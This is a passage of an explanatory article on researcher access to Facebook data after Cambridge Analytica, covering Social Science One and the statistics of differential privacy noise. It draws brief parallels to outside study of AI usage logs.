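# Researcher access to platform data after Cambridge Analytica, and what it implies for access to AI usage logs

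## What happened to platform research after Cambridge Analytica?

Researcher access to platform data means the arrangements that let people outside a social media company study the company's records. Most of these records are trace data, such as the views, clicks, shares and messages that people generate by using an online service. One record might show only that account 50213 shared a link to a news story at 21:14 on 3 March, but millions of them together can show how a rumour travelled, or who was talking about a protest in the week before it happened.

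For about a decade, researchers collected much of this data through application programming interfaces (APIs), which let a program request data from a service. For example, a program could send Facebook the name of a political party's public page and get back the page's recent posts with the comments under each. Companies built APIs for app developers, but researchers used them too, as The Conversation's *Facebook's data lockdown is a disaster for academic researchers* explained in April 2018. Facebook had just closed or narrowed several of its APIs, following reports that a university psychologist had passed data on tens of millions of its users to a political consultancy, Cambridge Analytica.

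An AI usage log is the provider's record of what users asked a deployed AI system, what it answered, and what actions it took. One entry might contain a user's request to repair a payment script, the system's reply, and a note that the system edited two files and reran the tests. Outsiders who want to study these logs face much the same problem as social media researchers did after 2018.

### The quiz app

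The fullest step-by-step account is *In the Matter of Aleksandr Kogan and Alexander Nix*, a 2019 complaint from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. It consists of allegations, which both men settled. Kogan was a psychology lecturer at the University of Cambridge, and Nix was the chief executive of Cambridge Analytica.

In late 2013 or early 2014, Nix's firm learned that researchers at the university's Psychometrics Centre could predict a person's personality traits from the public pages that person had "liked" on Facebook. The firm wanted to sell voter profiling to US campaigns, and mutual contacts led it to Kogan, who knew how to analyse Facebook data and, crucially, already had an app registered on the platform.

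The first version of Facebook's main developer interface let an app collect data about the friends of anyone who installed it, even if those friends had never used the app. In April 2014 Facebook announced a new version without that permission, but existing apps could keep the permission for another year. Kogan's old laboratory app could therefore still collect friends' data when a new app could not.

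Kogan set up a company, Global Science Research, in May 2014, separate from his university post. In June it signed a contract with SCL Elections, an affiliate of Cambridge Analytica, to score the personalities of Facebook users in 11 US states and match them to voter records. Over the summer the survey company Qualtrics recruited Americans to answer questions and authorise the app for a few dollars each. Half of them at first refused to share their Facebook data. The app then displayed an assurance that it would not download names or "any other identifiable information". According to the FTC, it collected each user's Facebook ID, a permanent number that leads to their profile, along with their birthdate, city, likes and list of friends. It also collected much the same data about the friends, including their names.

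The paid participants mainly provided training data. Kogan used their survey answers and likes to fit an algorithm that could estimate personality from likes alone, then ran it on their friends, who had not taken the survey. His company sent the scores and matched voter records to SCL Elections. In 2015 it extended the work to the other 39 states and also handed over the Facebook data used to train the algorithm.

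Published figures for the scale of the data harvesting count different things. Facebook's first statement on the affair, *Suspending Cambridge Analytica and SCL Group From Facebook* (Grewal, 2018), reported that about 270,000 people had downloaded the app. The earliest press reports, summarised by Owen (2018) for Nieman Lab, put the number of harvested accounts at over 50 million. In April, Facebook's chief technology officer gave a figure of up to 87 million people in *An Update on Our Plans to Restrict Data Access on Facebook* (Schroepfer, 2018). Facebook said it did not know exactly what the app had shared and that this number was its best estimate of the maximum, according to TechRadar's *Cambridge Analytica may actually have data on 87 million users, says Facebook*. The FTC later alleged that the app had harvested data from 50 to 65 million of its users' friends. If Facebook's maximum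 is correct, each person who installed the app exposed about 320 others on average.

### Exposure and penalties

Facebook found out in 2015. It removed the app, then demanded and received written certificates from Kogan, Cambridge Analytica and a former associate, Christopher Wylie, that they had destroyed the data. On 16 March 2018, after hearing that some data had survived, Facebook suspended the firm. The next day The Observer published a whistleblower's account, and The New York Times ran its own report the same weekend. Facebook denied that there had been a data breach, because no one had hacked anything and, in Grewal's words, "everyone involved gave their consent". But the friends had consented only in the sense that their privacy settings did not forbid it.

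The certificates proved close to worthless. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, told Parliament when it closed its investigation that it had found what appeared to be the data in personal Gmail accounts and on various servers, along with signs that staff at two universities had received some of it (ICO, 2020).

The UK regulator had fined Facebook £500,000 in October 2018. Facebook appealed, then settled a year later without admitting liability, according to Hunton's *UK ICO Imposes Maximum Fine on Facebook for Compromising User Data*. In the US, Facebook agreed in July 2019 to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had violated a 2012 privacy order (FTC, 2019). The charges concerned years of misleading users about who could see their information, and included facial recognition and the use of phone numbers for advertising, although people often call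 the penalty the Cambridge Analytica fine. Facebook paid another $100 million for telling investors that misuse of data was a hypothetical risk when it already knew of a real case, according to *Facebook to Pay $100 Million for Misleading Investors About the Risks* (2019) from the SEC, the US securities regulator. Cambridge Analytica had filed for bankruptcy in May 2018.

Cambridge Analytica's misuse of personal data is well documented, but the evidence that it could swing elections is much weaker. The ICO concluded that the firm had built its models mainly with off-the-shelf tools and that its own staff worried about their leaders' public claims of influence. The first reports had tied the firm to the winning side of the UK's referendum on leaving the EU, but the ICO found no involvement beyond some early enquiries.

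### Why the scandal cut both ways

After the affair, professors Gary King and Nathaniel Persily founded Social Science One, a partnership meant to give selected researchers Facebook data. They called the affair "an academic scandal as well" because Kogan was an academic. The media scholar Axel Bruns disagreed. In *After the ‘APIcalypse’*, he argued that Kogan had acted as a developer and was a convenient scapegoat for Facebook, whose business was selling targeted advertising.

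The record favours Bruns's account of how Kogan got access. Kogan used a permission that Facebook offered to developers generally, and the FTC alleged that the company did not usually screen developers before giving them data. He did not go through a research programme, so this was not a failure of one. But the academic connection mattered. He had repurposed a laboratory's app, borrowed a method from university research, and presented the result to Facebook users as "a research app used by psychologists". Facebook staff would have had no easy way to tell his app from an honest psychology app that also asked for users' likes.

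Researchers could fairly say they had seen the trouble coming. The Conversation noted that Bernhard Rieder of the University of Amsterdam had written in 2013 about how much data Facebook's interfaces gave to outside apps. The scandal also strengthened the case for independent study. If a consultancy could quietly profile tens of millions of voters, legislators and the public had good reason to want someone other than Facebook to examine what was happening on the platform. Within weeks of the first reports, Facebook itself promised to help independent research on elections.

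The Cambridge Analytica scandal was a reason both to restrict access to platform data and to let more people examine it, and these aims conflicted for years. When Facebook later shut down a research project at New York University, it cited its settlement with the FTC. The agency replied in a public letter that the order did not bar exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest, according to IDDP's *Facebook’s excuses for shutting down research ring hollow*.

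### What Facebook closed in April 2018

Schroepfer announced the restrictions on 4 April 2018, in the same post that gave the figure of 87 million. Most took effect that day. Four of the restrictions mattered most to researchers.

| Interface | What apps could do before | What changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Events | Read guest lists and wall posts, with a host's or guest's permission | No guest lists or wall posts; only approved apps in future |
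| Groups | Read closed groups with a member's or administrator's permission | Approval needed from both Facebook and an administrator; no member lists, and no authors' names unless the member agrees |
| Pages | Read posts and comments on any page, without approval | Facebook must approve all future access |
| Instagram | Collect data through a public interface | Immediate shutdown |

Bruns reported that Facebook had planned the Instagram shutdown for 31 July but brought it forward without warning developers or researchers. Facebook also stopped apps from asking users for their political views, education or news reading, and required approval for any app that asked for likes or posts. These changes affected projects that relied on volunteers, such as the Danish project Digital Footprints, which had invited users to donate access to their private networks through a Facebook app. *An Update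 on Facebook App Review* (Archibong, 2018) reports that in May the company announced a fuller review of every app on the platform, and that by the end of July it was cutting off hundreds of thousands of inactive apps that had not applied for review.

This list does not include access to friends' data, the permission that Kogan had exploited. Facebook had announced the end of that permission in 2014, although the FTC alleges that some apps kept it until at least June 2018. The April restrictions mostly affected other kinds of access, including the Pages interface, which carried material that anyone could read in a browser. Facebook had also begun some of the tightening before the scandal; in February 2018 it was already limiting access to the IDs of people who posted in public forums.

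The best-known research tool to lose access was Netvizz, which Rieder had built to collect Facebook posts and comments in a spreadsheet. It gathered no personal data on users, according to The Conversation's *Facebook risks starting a war on knowledge*. *Apps and Their Affordances for Data Investigations* reports that more than 450 publications cite the article that introduced it. Netvizz failed the new review, for reasons that Facebook never made clear. Other research tools, including NodeXL and Rfacebook, relied on the same interfaces. Researchers had used them to study demonstrations through event pages, and political argument through public pages and groups. Without an API, researchers could still copy posts by hand, but not enough for a representative sample of an election or a disinformation campaign.

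Early reports that large-scale Facebook research had become "virtually impossible" were slightly exaggerated. Netvizz kept working in part for some time, in what Rieder called a "zombie existence", and Facebook could in principle approve a research app. But researchers now needed Facebook's permission, even to study whether Facebook spread false stories. Deen Freelon, who had written one of the affected tools, warned that without permission, researchers would be tempted to violate Facebook's terms by scraping the site, which means using a program to copy its pages.

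It is harder to say whether Facebook wanted this outcome. Bruns (2026), in *Nearly a Decade after the APIcalypse*, still calls the scandal a "convenient excuse" for platforms that disliked scrutiny. His best argument is that a rogue firm could always buy data from resellers or scrape it, while a university team mostly could not. This shows that the restrictions hurt academic researchers more than rogue firms, but it doesn't establish Facebook's motive. Facebook was under investigation on two continents, which gave it an ordinary reason to close anything that looked like a leak.

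### Checking a result

The closures made it harder to run new studies and to check whether old ones were right. Researchers can check a study through reproduction, which means rerunning its analysis on the same data to see whether the same result appears, or through replication, which means asking its question again with newly drawn data.

Suppose a team collects 100,000 posts from public Facebook pages in 2017 and reports that false stories got twice as many shares as true ones. To reproduce this result, other researchers apply the team's code and definitions to the same posts and check whether they get the same ratio. If they don't, someone has made an error or left a step undescribed. To replicate it, they collect new posts, perhaps from 2019, and check whether false stories still get more shares. If false stories no longer do, the first team may have been wrong. But Facebook may also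 have changed its ranking, or users may have changed their habits, so only a reproduction can isolate a mistake in the original work.

Open APIs supported replication reasonably well, since a second team could send its own requests. Reproduction, which requires the original data, was difficult even before 2018 because the platforms' terms forbade researchers to publish the data behind an article, even in anonymised form in a secure archive. *Facebook shuts the gate after the horse has bolted* (Bruns, 2018), an open letter with dozens of co-signatories, called this rule "deeply problematic" for checking results. Twitter had enforced a similar restriction in 2011, when it forced a popular service that made collected tweets publicly available to close. Researchers continued to share datasets privately anyway. After 2018, replication became difficult too. As other platforms closed their interfaces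 in later years, scholars began to speak of a "data abyss" in which even basic replication studies were no longer feasible (Burnat and Davidson, 2026, *The Accountability Paradox*).

A second team can check a result only if it has the data, the method and permission to use both. The method is usually the easiest to supply, because the first team can publish its code. Permission is harder. Kogan broke Facebook's rules by passing a dataset to someone else, and a reproduction requires the same kind of sharing, or at least a way for someone else to work on the records where they are. A flat ban on sharing therefore stops a careful second team as well as Cambridge Analytica. The open letter proposed to separate the two cases with a dedicated research API, review by ethics boards and controlled archives of the kind that geneticists already use. Much of what followed can be read as an attempt to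 make the same distinction, including Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which gives approved researchers a legal route to platform data.

Researchers depend on the company even more when they study AI usage logs. A researcher shut out of Facebook's interfaces could still read the posts on a public page, but conversations with an AI system are normally not public. Individual users can share their own, but only the provider holds the full log, so only the provider can say what people in general ask the system and how it responds. On what terms should others be able to study the log and let a second team check their findings?

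## How did Social Science One work, and what did it deliver?

Days after the Cambridge Analytica story broke, Facebook chief executive Mark Zuckerberg phoned Gary King, a political scientist at Harvard, and asked him to study Facebook's effect on the US election. According to King, whom the Munich professor Simon Hegelich quotes on his blog Political Data Science, Zuckerberg was reluctant to give him all the data he needed or to let him publish without approval. King told The Harvard Crimson that this could not work because he was an independent academic. He and Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, proposed a different arrangement, which Facebook announced on 9 April 2018, five days after closing its interfaces.

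### The design

In *A New Model for Industry–Academic Partnerships*, King and Persily (2019) start from the problem that a company will not let any one person both see all its data and publish freely. Its employees and consultants see the data but need permission to publish, while outside academics can publish what they like but see very little. King and Persily proposed using two groups of academics, one with full access to the data and the other free to publish.

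The first group was a commission of senior scholars. Its core members signed confidentiality agreements and gave up the right to publish from what they saw, in return for being able to see what data Facebook held and ask how its systems worked. The second group was researchers who applied for a particular dataset and could publish their findings. The commission addressed the conflict between Facebook's trade secrets and the public's need to trust the data, since people whom other academics respected could look inside the company and vouch for the data it released. If Facebook broke the agreement, the commission had a duty to announce it without asking Facebook first.

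The commission's two co-chairs, King and Persily, also made the final decision on every proposal. They might reject one because, for example, they knew of an unannounced lawsuit in which a court could demand the researcher's files. A rejected applicant had no way to tell such a reason from a wish to protect Facebook.

Seven foundations, later eight, paid for the research so that grant holders would not depend on Facebook's money. The foundations ranged from the Charles Koch Foundation, known for backing libertarian causes, to the Omidyar Network. They pooled their contributions and had no vote on proposals, which kept any one of them from steering the results. The Social Science Research Council (SSRC), a US non-profit, organised outside peer review so that neither Facebook nor the foundations could pick friendly researchers. Facebook also gave up any right to approve publications, so it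 could not block unfavourable findings.

Facebook still kept much control. It appointed the co-chairs together with the foundations, it had to agree to the general topic, and its lawyers decided which data could be shared. King and Persily argued that no company would take part on other terms. The first call for proposals, the Social Science Research Council's *Social Media and Democracy Research Grants* (2018), told applicants not to focus on Facebook's internal policies, decisions or product development. A team could therefore study which age groups clicked on false stories, but not why Facebook's managers had chosen a ranking that spread them.

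### From proposal to publication

Suppose that in 2018 a team wanted to answer that question about age groups. Its leader needed a doctorate, a university post and approval from the university's ethics board. The team described, in up to five pages, the quantities it would estimate and the statistical methods it would use. These details were binding, and a new type of analysis required a new application. A successful team could receive up to $50,000 and up to 12 months of access.

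The Social Science Research Council had three to ten outside reviewers read each proposal. Two ethics specialists then wrote a report on each finalist before the co-chairs made their decision.

The team's university then signed Facebook's *Research Data Agreement*. It required researchers to show Facebook their drafts at least 30 days before publication, so that Facebook could identify confidential or personal information for removal. After that they were free to publish. They also promised not to patent inventions that came from Facebook's confidential information. An addendum, less generous than the published design, let Facebook approve or deny each request for data and withdraw its research tools at any time. Facebook supplied the data "as is", with no warranty of accuracy.

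King and Persily wrote in February 2020 that Facebook had kept its promise to let them choose the researchers. Facebook deserves credit for its conduct up to then, but the researchers' own contract did not guarantee that King and Persily would have that choice.

Approved researchers connected to a remote system and ran their code on Facebook's computers, without ever receiving a copy of the data. At the launch, King said the system would log every character they typed, according to *Social Science One set to release massive trove of Facebook data* (2018), a Harvard announcement. This was a direct response to the case of Kogan, who had been able to pass on the data he collected without anyone noticing. King called it a change from individual to collective responsibility.

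The arrangement also made findings harder to check. King and Persily had promised that every study would leave a full archive of its data and procedures for other academics, with the code open to all. Under the contract, researchers could share code and methods but not the data, and they had to stop using the data when the project ended. A second team therefore had to get its own approval and sign its own contract before it could rerun the first team's code. Even then, it could check only the analysis, because it could not compare the dataset with Facebook's original records. This limit mattered in 2021, when an error in the data came to light.

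Some researchers decided that the requirements were too demanding. Philip Howard of the University of Oxford told Times Higher Education that, under the terms, the data was not worth his team's time and effort. He asked why people who had already passed review by a body such as the European Research Council also needed Social Science One's approval.

### Twenty months of waiting

Social Science One launched on 11 July 2018. Bloomberg's *Facebook to Give Scholars Petabyte of Data on Misinformation* (2018) reported that the promised data would cover almost all public web addresses (URLs) that Facebook users had clicked on in the past year, with the age, gender and ideology of the people who engaged with them. Facebook would update the data continuously, adding about 2 million new addresses a week, according to the Benton Institute's *Facebook opens up ‘overwhelming data set’ for election research*.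 The founders thought preparing the data would take about two months.

About six months later, King and Persily reported in *Update from Gary King and Nate Persily* that Facebook could not yet deliver the dataset. Researchers would get a "light" version first, and King and Persily predicted that the full one would follow in the summer of 2019. In April 2019 Facebook and its partners named the first grant winners, more than 60 researchers from 30 institutions in 11 countries (Schrage and Nayak, 2019, *First Grants Announced for Independent Research on Social Media’s Impact on Democracy*). More than 50 researchers came to a training event in June. The data they received there consisted of links with their titles and summaries, the country where people had shared each link most, and any fact-checkers' ratings (DeGregorio, Hillenbrand and colleagues, 2019, *Preserving privacy while fostering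 meaningful research on elections and democracy*). The data did not show how many people had seen each link.

On 27 August 2019, the foundations recommended winding the project down unless Facebook delivered the promised data by 30 September, according to the Social Science Research Council (2019). They had funded 83 scholars by then, but the scholars had only part of the data they expected, and some could not do their research at all. The council stopped reviewing new proposals but said it would pay existing grants in full either way.

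Three weeks later, on 18 September, Social Science One announced a dataset of about 32 million links. It added counts of public shares and of users who had flagged a link as spam, hate speech or false news. It still did not show who had seen the links, which was the main information researchers had been waiting for. The funders decided not to extend their support, though Facebook and Social Science One continued without them. The original grant programme was to end by the close of 2019, according to the Hewlett Foundation, one of the eight funders.

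The fuller dataset was expected to take two months but took twenty, arriving in February 2020. King and Persily, in *Unprecedented Facebook URLs Dataset now Available for Academic Research*, called it one of the largest social science datasets ever constructed.

| | Promise, July 2018 | Release, September 2019 | Release, February 2020 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Links | Almost all public links clicked in the past year | About 32 million | About 38 million |
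| Numbers in the dataset | Over 500 billion | 544 million | Over 10 trillion |
| Period | Past year, then continuous updates | January 2017 to February 2019 | January 2017 to mid-2019 |
| Who viewed and clicked | By age, gender and ideology | Not included | By age, gender, country and month; also political leaning in the US |

### What a row contained

The dataset had two main kinds of table. In the first, each row covered one link and gave its domain, the date it appeared on Facebook, any verdict from fact-checkers, and the number of users who had reported it. In the second, each row described how one group of people had responded to a link. For example, a row might record that 41,000 women aged 25 to 34 in Italy viewed a certain news story in March 2018, that 2,300 of them clicked on it, and that 190 shared it. The row would also count their comments and reactions, such as likes.

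The September dataset held 17 numbers per link on average, and the February one more than 260,000, because it had separate counts for every combination of country, month, age group and gender. Most of these combinations recorded little or nothing, since few Italian news stories, for example, have many readers aged 65 and over in Canada. The 10 trillion figure is therefore a poor guide to how much information researchers gained. The main gain was the data on views and clicks, which no internet company had given to academics before, according to King and Persily.

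The data left out much that researchers might have used. No row described an individual, and researchers could not see who had posted a link or follow it from one person to the next. Facebook excluded links with fewer than about 100 public shares, which Persily and Tucker call a serious limitation in *The Challenges and Opportunities for Social Media Research*. Hegelich pointed out that this threshold was the same in every country, though a link with 99 shares in Germany may matter more than one with 200 in the much larger US. Facebook also counted only the first time a user took a given action on a link, which hid the hyperactive accounts that often drive manipulation campaigns. It added random noise to the counts under differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much a data release can reveal about one person or action. Because the data began in January 2017, they did not cover the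 2016 US election or the Brexit referendum, the two events that had done most to create demand for such research.

Facebook nevertheless said the February release "delivers on the commitment we made in July 2018" (Nayak, 2020, *New privacy-protected Facebook data for independent research on social media’s impact*). Persily and Tucker more cautiously described the dataset as similar to the one promised. Hegelich put it at 0.1 percent of what Facebook had first announced, which seems too low. At 2 million new links a week, the same period would have yielded around 270 million links, and the release contained roughly a seventh of that number.

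### Why did it take so long?

The founders, King and Persily, explained the delay by saying that most of the twenty months was spent negotiating over Facebook's "increasingly conservative views of privacy and the law", getting groups within the company to agree, and waiting for it to build secure systems. Facebook sometimes argued that its settlement with the FTC and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, barred researchers from analysing data on individuals even after it had removed their names. The founders disagreed, but conceded that they would not be the ones to pay if a court sided with Facebook's lawyers.

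The legal worry had a real basis. Solomon Messing, who worked on the project at Facebook, explains in *Why you should care about privacy policy* that some lawyers read the GDPR's research exemption as covering only data originally collected for research. Facebook had collected its data for business. But the GDPR already applied in May 2018, two months before the launch, and the FTC's first order was years old. The law can therefore explain why Facebook was slow to deliver, but not why it made the promise. Apparently nobody had checked whether Facebook could keep it. The potential cost of a mistake did rise during the delay, when the FTC imposed a $5 billion penalty in July 2019.

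There is also good evidence that Facebook did real engineering work. It reported spending over $11 million and assigning more than 20 full-time staff, and Social Science One's founders, who had reason to complain, confirmed that it had built new systems. Facebook could have spent less if it had only wanted to stall.

On 11 December 2019 Social Science One's European advisory committee called the situation "untenable" and the data delivered so far "extremely limited in scientific value", in a statement that King and Persily also signed. The committee asked Facebook for the promised dataset and access to its APIs, asked the platforms to put their legal objections in writing, and asked public authorities to help arrange independent checks on platform data. The complaint about the dataset was accurate at the time, and the February release resolved part of it. The committee also doubted that other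 useful datasets would follow. It was largely right about this programme, whose 2023 call for proposals still offered an enlarged version of the same dataset. Large studies of the 2020 US election did follow, but under a separate arrangement with Facebook.

Axel Bruns, who had also opposed the API closures, argued that a partnership for selected researchers could not adequately replace working APIs. He had a strong case for research on public debate, because a list of links with counts cannot show what people said about a protest or who replied to whom. But the old APIs had never shown how many people saw a post or how old those people were. Researchers needed both kinds of access, but after 2018 they got only part of one kind, and they got it late.

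Hegelich, who led the only team at a German university in the programme, made the strongest criticism. In 2020, he and his colleagues called the programme a systemic failure. They argued that Facebook used privacy as an excuse, because it offered similar data to companies without adding noise. CrowdTangle, a Facebook tool for tracking public posts, even let its users find the names of people who had reacted to a post. This argument works for public shares and reactions, but it is much weaker for views and clicks, which Facebook had better reason to protect because users do not make them public.

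Hegelich's criticism of the governance is harder to answer. Facebook had a say in appointing the co-chairs, and researchers in the programme could not vote them out. King had co-founded Crimson Hexagon, an analytics firm that relied on access to Facebook's data, and Facebook suspended and then restored that access in the summer of 2018. Hegelich objected that Social Science One had no rules for conflicts of interest and had not disclosed this one until journalists reported it. He did not claim that the conflict had influenced King's work.

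He also thought the commission should have announced that Facebook had broken its agreement. The founders had considered this during the first delay and decided against it, on the grounds that Facebook was not hiding embarrassing data. Under their own published design, though, the commission would speak out if Facebook kept it from providing any information that research on the topic needed, whether or not that information was embarrassing. The founders did tell the public several times that Facebook had not delivered what it promised, but they had no way to penalize it. The foundations could withdraw their money, but Facebook did not need it, and neither the foundations nor the commission could make Facebook release anything.

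The available record better supports the view that Facebook was unprepared and frightened than the view that it deliberately planned to frustrate research, although the two are hard to tell apart from outside. Persily eventually favored a remedy close to the one the critics wanted. He and Tucker wrote that platforms sometimes seemed to use privacy law as a pretext for withholding data, and that governments should give platforms legal immunity for sharing data with researchers and then compel them to share it.

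### Results and present state

Facebook reported that 60 researchers in 17 labs had access when the February 2020 dataset came out. By April 2023, hundreds of researchers and more than 90 universities had signed the contract, according to Social Science One's *Request for Proposals*. There seems to be no public count of completed projects or published papers. One known result is a paper by Evans and King (2022), *Statistically Valid Inferences from Differentially Private Data Releases*, which offers methods for analysing the dataset despite its noise. Hegelich reported that in early 2020 nearly all the teams had agreed to publish together in a major journal, and that Social Science One had asked them not to publish or talk to the media before then. If so, teams held back some findings even after they had the data.

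Social Science One's most reusable product may have been its contract. Meta (called Facebook until 2021) used the project to negotiate standard terms for sharing data with universities, according to the Future of Privacy Forum (2023). These terms spared each university months of bargaining, but by 2023 Meta treated them as non-negotiable unless a provision was illegal where the researcher worked.

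Persily resigned as co-chair in October 2020. By then, Social Science One had moved into King's institute at Harvard with a small endowment, and King was asking colleagues how to restructure it. Facebook kept extending the dataset, which reached about 57 million links and nearly 40 trillion numbers. The application for access without funding had also been simplified to a three-page memo, reviewed every quarter.

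It is unclear whether the programme still accepts new teams. Neither Meta nor Social Science One appears to have announced its closure, but the newest post on Social Science One's blog dates from October 2020, and the latest known revision of its call for proposals dates from April 2023. An undated Meta page, *For researchers interested in accessing URL Shares*, still sends applicants to Social Science One, while Tech Policy Press' *There is more online election discourse than ever but researchers see less* lists it among the access programmes that Meta launched in the past.

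## How reliable was the Facebook dataset?

Facebook deliberately added noise to its URLs dataset and published how much it had added, so researchers could correct for it. In September 2021, Facebook admitted that it had also left out about half of its US users by mistake. Researchers could not account for this error until one researcher noticed that the numbers looked wrong.

### What the noise guaranteed

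The noise was there to satisfy differential privacy. *Guidelines for Implementing and Auditing Differentially Private Systems* (Kifer, Messing and colleagues, 2020) gives the formal definition. Four of the paper's five authors were paid privacy advisers to Facebook, though they kept editorial control.

Let D be a dataset, and let D′ be the same dataset with one person's records added or removed. Let M be the partly random procedure that turns a dataset into a published table. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible tables,

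Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The privacy guarantee means that Facebook would have been almost as likely to publish the same table if you had never used Facebook. The number ε sets how close "almost" is, and δ is roughly the small probability that this limit fails. Smaller values mean more privacy. Suppose someone tries to work out from the table whether it includes your records, and accepts a 5 percent risk of wrongly deciding that it does. Their chance of correctly detecting your records is at most a little over 8 percent if ε is 0.5 and about 14 percent if ε is 1. If ε is 3, the limit is about 100 percent, so the guarantee provides essentially no protection against this test.

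This definition protects everything one person did. Facebook promised a weaker guarantee, action-level protection, in which D and D′ differ by a single action, such as one person's click on one link. Nobody could tell from the table whether you had clicked on a particular article, but they might learn something about your habits over thousands of articles. Kifer and colleagues give the example of a release with an ε of 0.001 per action. Someone who took 1,000 actions has an overall ε of roughly 1, and someone who took 3,000 has an ε of roughly 3, which is close to no protection.

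Facebook chose the amount of noise with heavy users in mind. *Exact Privacy Analysis of the Gaussian Sparse Histogram Mechanism* (Karrer, Kifer and colleagues, 2022) reports from the dataset's codebook that a user at the 99th percentile of activity had viewed 51,914 links. The noise added to views gave that user an ε of 0.349. Nearly all other users had stronger protection, except the most active 1 percent, who had weaker protection. Kifer and colleagues call action-level protection a "principled compromise". To protect everyone fully, Facebook would have had to add more noise or discard some of its heaviest users' activity data.

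### Which links the noise swamped

Facebook drew the noise from a normal distribution centred on zero, so it raised counts as often as it lowered them. For views, the standard deviation was 2,228 in every row, according to Karrer and colleagues. One person could change the number of views in a row by at most one, but a heavy user appears in tens of thousands of rows, and those small effects add up. Rarer actions needed much less noise. For shares, the standard deviation was about 14, judging by the error margins in Beers, Wilson and Starbird (2022), *The Demographics of United States Facebook Engagement with the Alternative Media Ecosystem*.

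The noise hardly matters for a popular link. If 41,000 Italian women aged 25 to 34 viewed a news story and 190 shared it, the noise typically moves the view count by a couple of thousand and the share count by a dozen or so. But a row with 300 true views might show 2,900, or −1,600. Facebook left the negative numbers in the table because changing them to zero would have raised averages.

Researchers could add rows together so that some of the noise cancelled out. The noise in a sum grows only with the square root of the number of rows, while the true count can grow much faster. But most rows were empty, and Facebook had to add noise to those too. One link's US audience in one month took up 126 rows, one for each combination of seven age categories, three gender categories and six categories of political leaning. The noise in their total has a standard deviation of about 25,000 views. A link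 with 10,000 American views that month therefore can't be reliably distinguished from a link with none, while the total for a link with 2 million is usually right to within 2 or 3 percent. Meta's *URL Shares FAQ* advises researchers to concentrate on the first month or so after a link appears, when most people engage with it, because later months add mainly noise.

Beers and colleagues saw how this affected disinformation research when they studied links about the White Helmets, a Syrian volunteer rescue group targeted by a long campaign to discredit it. Only 305 links in the dataset mentioned the group.

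| Website | Links counted | Estimated US shares | Margin of error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| nytimes.com | All topics | 44,979,839 | ± 142,096 (0.3%) |
| cbsnews.com | White Helmets only | 3,173 | ± 533 (17%) |
| 21stcenturywire.com | White Helmets only | 2,736 | ± 4,661 (170%) |

The last of these is a conspiracy website that was prominent in the campaign on Twitter. Its margin is much wider than that of CBS because its shares were spread over many more rows. The data can't show whether Americans on Facebook shared its White Helmets stories thousands of times or hardly at all. Beers and colleagues could conclude more by grouping websites together. "Alternative" sites had 42,000 to 64,000 shares on the subject, against 16,000 to 24,000 for mainstream ones.

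Most other teams stayed with large websites. *Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook* (Fraxanet, Germano and colleagues, 2024) covered only the most-viewed 1 percent of sites, which accounted for over 77 percent of US views. A French team needed only the overall popularity of news outlets and judged the noise low enough to estimate it reliably (*Uncovering the structure of the French media ecosystem*, 2021). The dataset was good for comparing big outlets but poor for following a single link or a small campaign, which many people studying election interference wanted to do. King and Persily had warned at the release that the noise might make some valid questions impossible to answer.

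### Correcting for the noise

Noise also biases some results, in ways that don't average out. Suppose a researcher wants to know how clicks relate to comments, and that in truth every ten extra clicks go with one extra comment, a slope of 0.1. The true number of clicks varies from row to row with a standard deviation of 40, which is a variance of 1,600. Noise with a standard deviation of 40 adds another 1,600. A simple regression of comments on the noisy clicks then shrinks the slope by the factor

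true variance / (true variance + noise variance) = 1,600 / (1,600 + 1,600) = 1/2

The researcher finds a slope of 0.05 instead of 0.1. Half of the variation in recorded clicks is now random and has nothing to do with comments. Many rows with high recorded clicks are there only because the noise happened to be positive, and they have no more comments than other rows. A bigger sample doesn't help: with ten million rows, the researcher gets the wrong answer very precisely. (Noise in the comments would make the slope less certain but would not shrink it.)

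Statisticians call this attenuation, and it is an old problem in fields that can't measure their variables directly. *Attenuation Bias with Latent Predictors* (Jerzak and Jessee, 2025) shows that it often makes effects in political science look much too small. In regressions with several variables, the bias is less predictable, and Evans and King warn that noise can also exaggerate an effect or reverse its sign.

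Evans and King's correction depends on Facebook having published the noise level. In the example, the researcher sees a total variance of 3,200 in recorded clicks and knows from the codebook that 1,600 of it is noise. The other 1,600 is real variation. Because that is half the total, the estimated slope is half its true size, and the researcher should double it. Evans and King extended this reasoning to linear regressions with many variables and to descriptive statistics, and released free software that applies the corrections. Facebook adapted the software for Python.

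The correction makes results less precise. Doubling the slope also doubles its standard error, so an estimate of 0.05 ± 0.01 becomes about 0.10 ± 0.02. If clicks explain only a little of the variation in comments, the corrected estimate is about as precise as one from the true counts with half as many rows. King and Persily similarly said that using the noisy data would usually be like having a large sample instead of all the data. The lost precision matters little with over 600 billion rows, but it may leave a study of 305 links far too imprecise to be useful.

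Some calculations cannot be corrected exactly for the noise, including the weighted averages that Fraxanet and colleagues used, so they checked that the signal was much stronger than the noise. Their signal-to-noise ratios were above 100,000. Buntain, Bonneau and colleagues had found in *Measuring the Ideology of Audiences for Web Links and Domains* that a ratio of 16 was enough to estimate an audience's politics reliably.

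### Did public links need protection?

Facebook added noise to the data on what people did with links, but not to the web addresses, which the dataset listed in full. Critics objected that Facebook was protecting links that were already public. Kifer and colleagues agree that the links were public. But whether a particular person clicked on a link to a website for gay teenagers, for example, is private even though anyone can visit the site.

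Although the table contained only totals for groups, exact counts in some rows could have revealed what an individual did. Most rows did not pose this risk. But suppose exactly one man over 65 in a small country clicked on a link to a clinic's page, and a neighbour knows of only one such man with a reason to visit it. An exact count would all but confirm the neighbour's guess, and adding noise to the count would prevent that.

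Facebook first planned to use k-anonymity, which makes each person indistinguishable from at least k − 1 others and resembles the minimum group sizes used in some studies of AI usage logs. It switched to differential privacy after privacy experts objected that k-anonymity gave no real guarantee. King and Persily had thought that group totals, vetted researchers and monitored computers would be enough protection. They called differential privacy "a technological solution to a political problem" and accepted it because Facebook's lawyers would accept it.

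The critics' complaint about the amount of noise was reasonable, though they were wrong about what the noise protected. Facebook added enough noise to make the table safe even if a hostile stranger obtained it, but the people who saw it had signed contracts and worked on a system that recorded what they did.

### The missing half

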